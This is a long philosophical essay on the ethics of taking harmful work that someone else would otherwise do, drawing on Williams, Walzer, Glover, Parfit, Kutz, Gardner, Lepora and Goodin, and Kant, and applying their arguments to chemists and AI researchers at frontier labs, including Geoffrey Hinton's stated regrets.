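The trouble with this defence is that it would protect any strong moral feeling. A man who feels sick at the thought of his daughter marrying a foreigner also believes that the marriage would be wrong, and his neighbours can't refute him by calling him squeamish either. But they can ask for his reasons, and Williams agreed that the accusation may rightly lead someone to consider why he thinks an act is wrong, and how seriously he thinks so. George could answer by describing what nerve gas does to people, while the father would probably find it harder to give a reason.

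### Acting from a conviction and admiring oneself for it

The critic may be objecting to George's motives, claiming that he cares more about being a good man than about the people the weapons might kill. Williams discussed this objection in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1976). The philosopher Jonathan Glover had written of a "possessive attitude" towards one's own virtue, and Williams asked when that description fits someone who refuses to do a detestable thing.

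Williams began by giving up some easy defences of refusal. He assumed that the agent can be certain, beyond reasonable doubt, that refusing will lead to something worse. Opponents of utilitarianism sometimes reply that people who make threats can't be trusted to keep their word, so giving in would achieve nothing. Williams called this a cop-out as a general answer, since it is sometimes a good bet that giving in will work. He thought utilitarians cheat in the same way when they imagine remote side effects that happen to support the respectable answer. Both groups are looking for a consequentialist argument to support a feeling that never depended on consequences.

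If "self-indulgent" meant only that someone had knowingly done less good than he could, the word would add nothing to the utilitarian's original complaint. Williams therefore assumed that it refers to a particular kind of motive, and gave two examples to show that this motive has no special connection with rejecting utilitarianism. A man who courageously does what he takes to be his duty, and dies in a project that does more harm than good, may be foolish, but nobody would call him morally self-indulgent. A utilitarian might abandon someone who depends on him, for the sake of the general welfare, because he enjoys seeing himself as a virtuous utilitarian, and he would deserve the accusation even though his reasons are utilitarian.

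Williams thought a man's generosity becomes self-indulgent when he thinks about how generous he is, and takes pleasure in having expressed it, instead of thinking about what somebody needs. Generous people don't reason from the premise "I am a generous man", even when they know that they are generous. Williams compared a man who acts out of great love for Isolde with one who acts to preserve his image of himself as a great Tristan.

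This charge could be awkward for Williams, who had defended George by appealing to his integrity. If George refused in order to preserve his integrity, he would be thinking about himself, as the critic suspects. Williams answered that integrity isn't a motive, and perhaps not even a virtue. A person of integrity acts on concerns about other things. So George can refuse because the laboratory makes poison gas, and other people can admire his integrity even if he never thought about it.

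Williams made a similar point about the words "not through me", which people use when they refuse to take part in an evil that will happen anyway. Someone who says this is talking about himself, but Williams argued that we can't tell from the words why he refuses. He might be afraid of contamination, and the critic could fairly call him a coward. He might be too proud to let anyone else supply him with reasons for doing it. Or he might hate what the work is for and also refuse to let other people's threats or example push him into it, in which case his motive isn't self-indulgent at all.

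Williams has a good answer to the charge that George refuses only to keep his own hands clean, but it isn't a complete defence of refusing. Even if George cares only about the victims of chemical weapons, the critic can still ask why he doesn't protect them by taking the job and keeping his rival out.

It can also be hard to know which motive George has. Williams admitted that this is hard to tell about other people and, in a different way, about oneself. He thought that it counts in someone's favour if he suffers for what he does. George loses a decent salary, but his wife and children lose it too, which makes his sacrifice weaker evidence than it would be if he were single. What he does afterwards might be better evidence. If he goes on worrying about the laboratory, and helps the older chemist look for a less dangerous candidate, he evidently cares about the weapons. If he loses interest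 as soon as someone else has the job, the critic has a point. The critic also has a point about an AI researcher who turns down a frontier lab because she thinks its work reckless, and then stops thinking about the recklessness.

People who accept such jobs can also be self-indulgent. Like the man who sees himself as a virtuous utilitarian, a researcher may be attached to the idea that she is brave enough to do what more delicate people won't.

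### Dirty hands

Even if George takes the job and is right to do so, he might still feel that he has done something wrong. The American political theorist Michael Walzer defended this possibility in *Political Action* (1973), a paper on what he called the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. Walzer started from a disagreement between the philosophers Thomas Nagel and R. B. Brandt. Nagel had suggested, unhappily, that people sometimes face a choice between two wrong courses of action, when they can avert a disaster only by violating an important moral principle. Brandt replied that this could not happen, because there are always guidelines and calculations that would show which course was right.

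Walzer sided with Nagel. In his best-known example, a politician has come to power promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the colony's capital, and his officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he gives the order because he thinks he has to, for the sake of the people who would otherwise die. Walzer thought that he may be right to do so but is still guilty of wronging the prisoner, however many people he saves. Walzer wrote of the moral politician that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him", because a man who was only moral would have refused and a man who was only a politician would have pretended that nothing was wrong.

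Walzer thought such a politician should face some form of punishment or penance, not just private anguish. That is hard to arrange for someone who has broken a moral rule but perhaps no law that anyone will enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces the tradition back to Machiavelli, and distinguishes people who think great leaders aren't subject to ordinary rules from more reluctant defenders, who insist on calling a necessary evil an evil. Walzer is one of the reluctant defenders.

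It isn't obvious that any of this applies to George. In the essay on self-indulgence, Williams deliberately kept dirty hands apart from the choices he was discussing, because politicians differ from private individuals. Citizens expect and trust a politician to achieve results that require unpleasant acts. Moral expectations also govern international politics less than they govern the rest of life, at least in settled communities. Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, argues by contrast that the problem isn't fundamentally political.

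Zaibert seems right that if the politician wrongs his prisoner, he does so because of what torture is, not because he holds office. A private citizen who tortured the man to find the bombs would wrong him too. If anything, Williams's point about trust counts against technologists. The politician can say that voters chose him to make such decisions, but George can't, and neither can an engineer who decides that the world will be safer if her company builds a dangerous technology before its competitors do.

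The harder difference is that Walzer's politician has an identifiable victim, as Jim would, and George does not. At most, George has helped to put many people in danger without asking them. That may well be a wrong, but it is a vaguer one than torture, and people impose small risks on strangers every time they drive.

### The lorry driver

Williams's best-known example of regret, from his essay "Moral Luck", is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) discusses a version in which the driver is sober, attentive and keeping to a safe speed when the child darts out in front of him. Anyone who saw the accident would regret it, including a passenger in the cab, but we would expect the driver to feel something more, because he was the one who killed the child. Williams called this agent-regret. The driver's friends will tell him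 that he couldn't have helped it, and they will be right to. But Williams thought we would have some doubts about a driver who accepted this too easily.

Agent-regret differs from remorse, in which a person believes he did wrong. The driver needn't believe this. Williams thought people can also feel agent-regret about something they did on purpose and for the best, when two moral requirements conflicted and they could meet only one. They wish they hadn't had to do it, but they don't necessarily wish they had acted otherwise.

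Philosophers use the term "moral residue" for the feelings and obligations that remain after a justified choice of this kind. W. D. Ross, who held that duties can conflict, thought that we should break a promise without shame when doing so relieves someone's distress, but that we must still make it up somehow to the person we let down. In an example of Joel Feinberg's, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Most people think that he should pay for the furniture, even though he was entirely justified.

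### Is it irrational to regret doing right?

A utilitarian may think agent-regret is a mistake, just as she would think it a mistake for George to feel guilty after taking the job. Brandt's reply to Nagel has the same implication. If a calculation shows which of two actions was right, the reasons for the other were simply outweighed, and there is nothing to regret.

One answer is that the regret doesn't contain the mistake the utilitarian finds in it. The lorry driver is horrified that he killed a child, which he did. He doesn't believe he was careless, so telling him that he drove well doesn't correct any mistake in his thinking.

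Williams gave another reply in the 1976 essay. Utilitarians who want people to discount their moral feelings like to cite the lapsed Catholic who no longer believes in God but still feels guilty when he misses Mass. He knows he would be better off without the guilt. But he has rejected all the beliefs behind it, whereas George still hates chemical weapons, and most utilitarians would want him to go on hating them. They need him to keep the conviction but feel nothing when he acts against it, and Williams saw no reason to think that people can do both.

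A utilitarian can agree, and say that regret is useful even though it is mistaken. Hare held roughly this view, which implies that George's bad feelings would show that his upbringing had worked. Walzer objected that useful guilt depends on people believing that they are guilty. The more a politician accepts the utilitarian's explanation, the less guilt he will feel and the less useful it will be.

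These replies work better for the lorry driver than for Walzer's politician. A person can feel agent-regret without believing he acted wrongly, so he can feel it about a right act without contradicting himself. Walzer claimed that the politician did what he ought to have done and is guilty all the same, and the driver's case won't make that easier for some readers to accept. On the other hand, agent-regret seems too mild for the politician, who, unlike the driver, caused the harm deliberately by ordering someone's torture.

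The claim about obligations depends much less on this dispute. The hiker should pay for the furniture however much or little regret he feels. Even a utilitarian can usually accept that, since cabin owners are better off if hikers pay. So someone who is sure that regretting a right act is irrational may still owe something to the people the act harmed.

### Hinton's "normal excuse"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks led to today's AI, has applied the older chemist's argument to his own career. The New York Times (2023) reported on 1 May that Hinton had resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that a part of him now regretted his life's work. He told the newspaper that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." The newspaper also reported that, when people asked how he could work on something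 potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project to build the atomic bomb, as saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, but that he no longer gave this answer.

Hinton had once behaved much more like George. In the 1980s he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada because he was reluctant to take money from the Pentagon, which then funded most AI research in the United States. He is deeply opposed to using AI on the battlefield. Plenty of other researchers were taking the Pentagon's money, so he could have stayed and consoled himself with the normal excuse that someone else would do the work if he didn't.

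CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) quotes Hinton as having no "guilty regret", meaning the regret of someone who knew at the time that he shouldn't be doing what he did. He said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, though he wished he had thought about safety earlier. A year later an interviewer asked whether he felt responsible for pushing humanity into such a dangerous situation. In Sun (2025), *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*, he answered that he had expected AI to be mainly good and hadn't been very aware of the risks, that many people had developed it together, and that without him things might have been delayed by "a week or two". He did regret a bit that AI was arriving faster than expected, perhaps too fast for people to work out how to live with it.

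None of this is remorse, since Hinton denies that he did wrong. He says that he didn't know the risks and that somebody else would have done the work anyway. Ignorance is a good answer to blame, but it doesn't remove agent-regret, because the lorry driver didn't know that the child was there either. That somebody else would have done the work is a worse answer to blame, as the case of Franz the SS officer showed, but one might expect it to answer agent-regret better than ignorance does. Some philosophers hold that people can feel agent-regret only about outcomes in which they played a decisive part, and a man who brought AI forward by a week or two hardly did.

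This condition seems too strict. Suppose a second lorry was following so closely that it would have hit the child a moment later. The first driver made almost no difference, but it would be strange if he therefore felt no worse than a bystander. It is more plausible that Hinton's share is small because so many people contributed, as he says himself, than that he has no share because he was replaceable.

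His 2023 remark is probably the closest he has come to agent-regret. He regretted his own work, and people don't usually need to console themselves for something they had no part in. By 2025 he mostly regretted how quickly AI is coming, as anyone worried about it might. This isn't strong evidence that his feelings had changed. The words about regretting his life's work are Metz's paraphrase, and the later statements are short answers to interviewers, one of whom had just asked him whether humanity's predicament was his responsibility.

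### What a person who joins may owe

A researcher who joins a frontier lab today can't say, as Hinton did, that they weren't very aware of the risks. Joe Carlsmith, for instance, already feared a catastrophe when he joined Anthropic. If something terrible happens, people like him will be more like Walzer's politician than the lorry driver, since they will have known the danger and taken part for reasons they thought good enough. Those reasons may be good enough, but the people exposed to the risk didn't agree to it, and they could reasonably expect something from those who decided to run it.

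They could at least expect candour. On Walzer's view, a politician who pretends that his hands are clean is no longer a moral politician. Similarly, a researcher who thinks her company's product might kill everyone shouldn't tell her neighbours that it is just a clever search engine. Candour can be hard for an employee. Hinton told The New York Times that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left, and Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* quotes his later explanation that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He added that Google had acted very responsibly, so he wasn't exposing a scandal.

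Companies can be candid too. Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton is pleased that Anthropic warns people about its own technology. Kennedy adds that if the AI bubble bursts, the company's new investors will have only themselves to blame, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned them. That is fair to investors, who could have chosen not to invest. People who haven't bought shares face the same danger, and a warning doesn't let them avoid it. So candour can't meet all of a company's obligations, although it does allow the public to demand that governments step in.

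A researcher who justifies her job this way should be ready to leave it. She joined because of certain beliefs, perhaps that the lab would carry on without her, that the next candidate would be less careful, and that she could make the models safer. If she stops believing them, she no longer has her reason for being there. She would do well to decide beforehand what would change her mind, because a salary and likeable colleagues will make it harder to notice when those beliefs no longer hold. Hinton was seventy-five and had won the Turing Award when he left Google after more than a decade. George, with small children and poor health, would find it much harder to leave, and an older chemist who cared about him might have warned him of that before he accepted the job.

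Repair is the most difficult of the three. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* looks for ways to respond without blame to someone who has accidentally harmed another person. It draws on tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, and on restorative justice, in which the people involved in a harm meet to put things right. The lorry driver can visit the child's parents or help with the funeral. An AI researcher could do something similar about limited harms, such as frauds committed with a model she helped build. But she can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe that leaves no survivors, so she has to meet any obligation in advance, by working to make the catastrophe less likely.

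This might include work that her employer doesn't want. Hinton has been doing some of it since he left. In September 2026 he addressed a briefing on AI for United States senators (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*), and in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). He may not think of this as making amends, since he doesn't feel guilty, but Williams's distinction suggests that it doesn't much matter. Someone who constantly talked about how her work at the lab tormented her but did nothing about the risk would be attending to her own conscience instead of to the people in danger, which is what George's critic accused him of.

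## Does taking part make one complicit if the work would happen anyway?

George would develop the weapons, but other people would use them. If a general later gasses a village with something George made, George may be complicit, meaning that he shares responsibility for a wrong that others commit or that a group commits together. But if the older chemist is right that the laboratory would have produced the gas without George, it is hard to see how George could share responsibility for deaths that his work made no difference to.

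### Beans and torturers

Jonathan Glover's paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) opens with a scientist very like George. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no research into chemical and biological weapons, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover found this argument hard to answer and alarming, because a hired killer could also say that someone else would do the job.

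He first dealt with a similar excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week they plan to do it again, but some of them now have moral doubts. Each plate holds a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the difference that a single bean makes, so one bandit suggests that each of them take one bean from every plate. The villagers go as hungry as before, but no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone.

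Glover's principle of divisibility holds that when harm is a matter of degree, and a hundred acts like mine add up to a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover's paper, applies the principle to the bandits, making each responsible for the equivalent of one villager's lunch, just as he was the week before.

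Parfit described a crueler version. At first, each of a thousand torturers has his own victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn but is in severe pain by the end of the day. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

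Parfit thought that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so that each torturer adds a little to a thousand people's suffering. But he knew that many people disagree, and think that a lone torturer does nothing wrong if he makes an imperceptible difference to victims who are already in pain from natural causes. He therefore argued, in terms they could also accept, that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He thought any plausible moral theory needs this claim. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each can say that his own shot made no difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong.

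### Why George is not a bandit

George's contribution isn't small, since he might invent a new gas. His excuse is that somebody else would have made a contribution at least as large. If he turns down the job, his rival gets it, whereas the villagers keep a hundred beans between them if one bandit stays at home and nobody takes his place.

Glover treated "someone else will do it" as a separate argument. He thought the most promising reply was to look for side effects. A scientist who refuses might do something useful instead, and might make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. One who accepts, and then works as slowly as he can without being sacked, has to lie all the time, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. But Glover admitted that these considerations will not always be enough. He imagined a scientist with little influence, a large family and almost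 no chance of finding other work. This scientist's situation is close to George's, and Glover gave no assurance that he should refuse.

Parfit's proposal doesn't apply to George either. Both gunmen fired, so there are two acts to consider together. If George takes the job, his rival may be working elsewhere, so there is no second act to consider with George's. Considering everyone who works at the laboratory raises another problem, because Parfit defined the group who harm people as the smallest group of whom it is true that, if they had all acted differently, nobody would have been harmed. If every chemist has a replacement waiting, this group has to include the replacements, though they have done nothing yet. Parfit's rule for the torturers also requires that the harm be greatest when everyone in the group takes part, whereas in Williams's story it is greatest when George stays out.

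Parfit's treatment of rescues supports the older chemist. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift. I could be the fourth, or I could save ten other people elsewhere by myself, in which case a fifth person will take my place on the platform. Parfit thought I should obviously save the ten. MacAskill reasons the same way about careers, subtracting what would have happened anyway, and this works as well for harms as for rescues.

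Some jobs in a harmful industry are unlike George's, however. If frontier labs are short of talent, as 80,000 Hours suspects, an extra engineer may not be taking anyone's place. She is then much more like one of Glover's bandits, who each contribute a small part of a large harm, and Glover's and Parfit's answers do apply to her.

For everyone else, it would help if taking part in a wrong mattered in itself. Parfit's critics disagree about whether he was already committed to this view. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* reports that Eggleston thought Parfit was, and argues against Eggleston that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if mere participation doesn't matter in itself.

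### Kutz and the bombing of Dresden

Participation is the central subject of *Complicity* (2000), by the Berkeley legal philosopher Christopher Kutz. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, when hundreds of aircraft started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of people. The result would have been about the same if any one crew had not flown. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk about the book, sets out two assumptions that most of us learn as children: I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to it, and only if I could have controlled whether it happened. Neither condition was true of any single airman, so if the assumptions are right, none of them is accountable for the firestorm.

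In his chapter *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), Kutz holds that everyone who took part in the Dresden raid is accountable in some way for the firestorm, because each had what he calls a participatory intention, an intention to do his part in something that a group does together. Herlinde Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018) quotes his principle that I am accountable for what we do together "independently of the actual difference I make".

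Kutz's everyday example is a picnic. I buy the wine and you buy the cheese, and neither purchase makes much sense without our shared plan. Afterwards only I can say "I bought the wine", but either of us can say "we had a picnic". In the same way, a navigator who never touched a bomb can say "we bombed Dresden". His part in the raid makes him accountable, but Kutz thought that how he should answer for it, and to whom, depends on his position. The survivors may have a different complaint against him than against the commander who ordered the raid.

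If Kutz is right, George's rival is irrelevant to whether George is complicit. Once George joins the laboratory intending to do his part in its work, he is accountable for what it does, even if the result would have been the same without him. But it doesn't follow that he should refuse the job. Kutz's principle concerns who is accountable for a wrong after it has happened. The older chemist could agree with it and reply that George should accept being accountable for a slow weapons programme if this prevents a fast one.

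### Gardner and the arms dealer

The legal philosopher John Gardner thought that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without contributing causally to it. His *Complicity and Causality* (2007) distinguishes principals, who commit a wrong themselves, from accomplices, who contribute to a wrong that a principal commits. If I pay a hitman to shoot my enemy, I have caused a murder, but he is the killer and I am his accomplice. George would be a principal in developing the gas and at most an accomplice in the general's attack.

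Gardner's view doesn't help George, even though the attack would have happened anyway. An accomplice can contribute even if he is replaceable, just as Franz the SS officer killed even though he was replaceable. Suppose I lend a burglar a crowbar that he could easily have done without. He would have got into the house somehow, but he used my crowbar, so I contributed to the burglary. What a person caused depends on what happened, not on what would have happened otherwise. If the general uses George's formula, George has contributed to the attack, and his rival, who would have found a formula of his own, has not.

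An arms dealer who says that somebody else would have sold the weapons is claiming that his sales did no harm on balance. Gardner replied that the dealer has added his own sales and removed those of his competitors, and that he may not cancel one against the other. He has to justify his own sales, whereas he would never have had to justify theirs. He can cite his competitors' sales as part of a justification only if he went into the business to prevent them, which is not why arms dealers go into it.

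Gardner's argument counts against George less than it seems to. Gardner was sympathetic to the view that people should care as much about preventing other people's wrongs as about avoiding their own. He thought that failing to prevent a wrong can sometimes make someone an accomplice in it, so refusing the job would not guarantee that George avoided complicity. If George takes the job to keep his rival out, he can cite the rival's zeal in his defence, but he can't if he takes it for the salary. Gardner also leaned towards settling whether a contribution was justified before calling anyone an accomplice, so George might not be complicit at all if he acted for the right reason.

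George would probably have both reasons for taking the job, the money and the wrongs he would prevent by keeping the rival out. Gardner required only that the avoided wrongs figure in George's reasoning, so George could meet the condition by considering the rival briefly, even if he thought mostly about the money. A stricter test, which seems closer to what Gardner wanted, is whether George would still have taken the job if the rival had been as slow as he is.

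In reply, Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, argued that people can be accomplices without causing anything. He adapted a New Zealand case in which a man called Larkin heard some people at a party talking about robbing a liquor store and, by his own account, decided to stand outside and keep watch without telling them. The court found that he had arrived after the burglary was over, but suppose he had arrived in time and never needed to shout a warning. The burglary would have gone exactly as it would have without him, yet Kutz thought he would plainly be an accomplice. Gardner might say that Larkin replaced a burglary that had no lookout with one that had. Kutz answered that giving a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one also makes the murder different in that sense, but contributes nothing to the killing. He concluded that doing something that might have helped is enough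 to make someone an accomplice.

Kutz seems right about the lookout, but his dispute with Gardner makes little difference to George, whose work would go into the weapon. It matters more for people whose work nobody uses, such as an engineer whose frontier lab cancels her project. On Kutz's view she can still be complicit in what the lab goes on to do, while on Gardner's she tried to contribute and failed.

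### What makes complicity worse

An account of complicity would be of limited use if it treated a lab's chief scientist and its receptionist alike. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set out the differences in more detail in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Their short summary of the book, also called *On complicity and compromise* (2017), distinguishes co-principals, who carry out a wrong together and are each fully responsible for the result, from accomplices, who make a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits.

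The researchers' responsibility depends on what the wrong is. If building a dangerously powerful model is itself wrong, the researchers who build it are co-principals, and factors that reduce an accomplice's blame don't apply to them. If the wrong is the executives' decision to release it too early, the researchers are accomplices. If the lab is doing nothing wrong, nobody is complicit by working there.

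Lepora and Goodin argue that an accomplice's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her contribution, how much she contributes and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. She isn't to blame if she has no responsibility for her contribution, perhaps because someone forced her or she could not have known what she was contributing to. But as *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* points out, she can be to blame even if she shares none of the wrongdoer's purpose.

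These broad headings contain a longer list of factors, which *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* treats as a series of questions to ask about fertility doctors. One can ask them about a frontier lab too. Suppose its leaders are wrongly hurrying to release a model that might cause a catastrophe. One employee finds ways to make the model more capable, another tests it for dangerous behaviour, and a third runs the payroll. Their answers might look like this:

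| Factor | Capabilities post | Safety post | Support job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness: did she choose the work freely? | Yes, she has other offers | Yes, she has other offers | Less so if local jobs are scarce |
| Knowledge: does she know what she is contributing to, and that it is wrong? | She knows the work and has heard the warnings | She knows the dangers better than anyone | She may never have asked, but could |
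| Centrality: how many of the likely routes to the wrong need her work? | Some | Few for building the model, more for releasing it | Almost none |
| Proximity: how many choices and accidents lie between her work and the wrong? | Several | Few, because testing comes just before release | Very many |
| Reversibility: can anyone undo what she has done? | Hardly, once others know her method | Yes, until the release | Yes |
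| Timing: does her work come before the wrong, or keep it going afterwards? | Before | Before, and again with each new model | It keeps the company running throughout |
| Planning: does she help to decide what the lab will do? | Often | Sometimes, if she helps to set the conditions for release | No |
| Responsiveness: does she adapt her work so that the plan succeeds? | Yes | Yes, if she helps to fix what she finds | Hardly, she does what the job requires |
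| Shared purpose: does she want what the leaders want? | Largely | In part | She wants the company to survive |

The claim that the work would happen anyway bears on what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. They consider all the ways the wrong might come about, weight them by likelihood, and ask in what proportion of them the contribution is necessary. If the lab could do without the capabilities researcher in nine tenths of these, because someone equally good would probably take her place, her centrality is one tenth. Being replaceable therefore reduces her blame but doesn't remove it. The part that depends on centrality would disappear only if her replacement were certain, as George's more or less is in Williams's story.

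If George takes the job, he is in a worse position than a back-up assassin who never has to fire, even if the work would happen anyway. Lepora and Goodin count the back-up as complicit because the first assassin's gun might have jammed. George is like the first assassin, because he does the work himself and his rival is the back-up.

A safety tester ranks as more complicit on Lepora and Goodin's list than many people in that job would expect. She knows more about the danger than the payroll manager does, works closer to the release, and may have more say in it. If the lab refuses to release untested models, every release also depends on someone doing her job. But the list covers only what she contributes to the wrong, not any catastrophe she prevents, which might justify her contribution. Whether people should join harmful institutions in order to moderate them is a larger question.

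Support jobs also vary more than the payroll manager example suggests. In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz was mainly interested in the United States government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending the brutal interrogation of terrorism suspects after 2001. He thought much of the abuse would probably have happened without them, but that it still tainted them. A lobbyist who persuades politicians to leave a reckless lab alone might likewise be more complicit than many of its engineers.

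A job title can also make someone seem uninvolved when they are complicit. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps to plan a nuclear bomb with one who does a technical job on it to someone else's specification, purely for the pay. The second has a smaller role, but both are complicit.

### "I only work on safety"

The tester might object that she wants the model to be safe and doesn't want to hurry. She shares only part of the lab's purpose, so she should be answerable only for that part.

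Kutz discussed a similar excuse from Miriam, who has pacifist leanings but works in a university laboratory on technology that is funded by the Defense Department and will probably end up in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz thought this excuse fails because her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project. The tester's work also depends on a larger project, since nobody would pay her to test a model that the company didn't mean to use. But that project is to release a model that is safe enough to sell, and a person can want this without wanting to release it before anyone else does. So by Kutz's argument the tester takes part in the company's project, but she can still disagree with how the company pursues it.

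If partial sharing excuses the tester from part of the blame, though, it may excuse everybody. The capabilities researcher can say that she only makes computation more efficient, and a bomber's navigator can say that he only reads maps. People who are good at deceiving themselves would be the least complicit. Pauer-Studer raises this objection against Kutz, who appealed to what best explains Miriam's behaviour psychologically. Pauer-Studer points out that some people have no psychological difficulty separating their work from its results.

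One solution is to stop requiring a shared purpose. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would widen Kutz's principle to cover people who take part knowingly. Lepora and Goodin also think that knowingly contributing to a wrong is enough for complicity, whether or not one wants the wrong to happen. On this view, rejecting the lab's purpose doesn't free the tester from complicity. She can only say that she is less complicit than a colleague, and how much less doesn't depend on her own word.

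Her behaviour is better evidence. Suppose her tests show that the model gives useful advice on making a virus, and the company wants to release it soon. If she writes a report that explains the result away, she has adopted the company's purpose, even if she tells her friends otherwise. Refusing to sign would show that her own purpose is different. A tester who has never faced such a choice may not know which she would do.

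Pauer-Studer's own solution is to ask whether the description that is supposed to clear someone can be true, given the institution they work for. Her example is Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who prosecuted concentration camp officers for corruption and unauthorised killings, and had the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz arrested for two thousand murders. He was deeply shocked when he learned about the mass extermination of the Jews, so it is hard to say that he intended to take part in it. After the war he described himself as an investigator of war crimes. Pauer-Studer argues that he was complicit because he could not coherently claim to be a judge pursuing justice in a system that made justice impossible. His greatest success, a trial in Weimar, suited Himmler, who wanted to frighten camp commandants out of stealing.

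No AI company is remotely like the SS, but the same question applies to milder institutions. The tester says she makes AI safer. That is true if the lab sometimes delays a release or changes a model because of her work. But if it releases every model on schedule whatever she reports, her claim is false and she can't use it to distance herself from what the lab does. The claim is harder to fake than a private intention because it depends on what the lab does with her findings.

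Working on safety may not clear a researcher of complicity. Her testing can make a model safer but also easier to sell, and the sales can fund a more powerful one. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan distinguish how much of a group's harm a member can be blamed for from how much blame she deserves. The first grows with the intentions she shares with the others, the influence they have on each other and what they all know they are doing. A safety researcher who sits in the planning meetings, influences her colleagues and knows that they all understand the risk might therefore have to answer for much of what the lab does. But she may deserve little blame for it if she used those meetings to argue for delay.

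## What if everyone offered the job reasoned that someone else would take it?

The older chemist has one post to fill and makes his argument to one man, but recruiters for a large project could make the same argument to hundreds of people and be right each time.

Suppose that a weapons project has 100 posts and 140 qualified applicants. Forty are eager. The other hundred dislike the project and would be glad to see it shrink, but they need work. If one of them refuses, the project can still fill every post, and the same is true for up to 40 refusals. Each refusal after that leaves another post empty, so if all hundred refuse, 60 posts stay empty.

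Suppose a project has 60 posts and 100 applicants. A reluctant applicant who says "if I refuse, someone else will take the job" is right as long as at least 60 of the other 99 accept. If all 100 accept for this reason, each of them is right, but the project fills 60 posts that would have stayed empty if they had all refused. The claim is true of each applicant only because the others act on it. If they had all refused, it would have been false, since anyone who changed her mind would have filled an empty post.

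### Kant's test and the word "when"

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that we should act only on maxims that we could also will as universal laws. A maxim is a personal policy of the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to achieve E". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* sets out the test in four steps:

1. State the maxim.
2. Imagine a world in which everyone follows it in those circumstances, as if by a law of nature.
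3. Ask whether the maxim is even conceivable in that world. If it isn't, one must never act on it.
4. Ask whether one could rationally will to act on it there. If not, one has a looser duty that allows some exceptions.

Kant's best example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he doesn't intend to. If everyone did this whenever it suited them, nobody would believe anyone's promises, and there would be no practice of promising for him to abuse.

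A reluctant applicant's maxim might be "I will take harmful work, when someone else otherwise would, in order to support my family". If everyone follows it, all hundred accept, the project has more candidates than posts, and someone else would still have done each person's work. The applicant can still act on her maxim if everybody copies her, because she only needs other people to be no more scrupulous than she is, whereas the lying promiser needs them to be more scrupulous than he is.

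Whether harmful work goes ahead anyway depends on how many people follow the maxim. The word "when" also makes this easy to miss at the fourth step, because she seems to be willing only that people do harmful work that would have gone ahead anyway, which is hard to object to.

An AI researcher might still be unable to will that everyone reason this way if she would suffer from the results. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) thought that Kant's formula works best when many people can act in the same way and the effects fall on everyone more or less equally. When people overfish, for example, each boat does very little harm to each person, but nobody could rationally will that everyone overfish, because he would suffer from the combined harm. A researcher who fears an AI catastrophe is in a similar position, since she would be among the victims.

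George probably wouldn't be harmed if everyone reasoned this way, because the gas is meant for other people. Parfit imagined a white hotel owner during segregation who is happy for every hotel to exclude black people, since no hotel will ever exclude him. Kant's formula tests an act with the question "What if everyone did that?", not "What if they did that to me?" A Kantian can't reply that the hotel owner would be wrong to will such a world, because the test is supposed to show which acts are wrong without assuming the answer.

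Korsgaard, who defends the formula, treats it as a test of whether our reasons are sufficient. On one reading that she discusses, a person who universalises an immoral maxim wills the defeat of her own purpose. If an applicant cares about the project's effects, and her full purpose is to earn a living without making the project any bigger, universal adoption of her maxim defeats that purpose, because the project ends up 60 workers bigger. Her reason also looks insufficient when everyone gives it. She accepts because the others would, they accept because she would, and nobody has explained why the posts should be filled at all. Neither objection applies to an applicant who wants only the salary.

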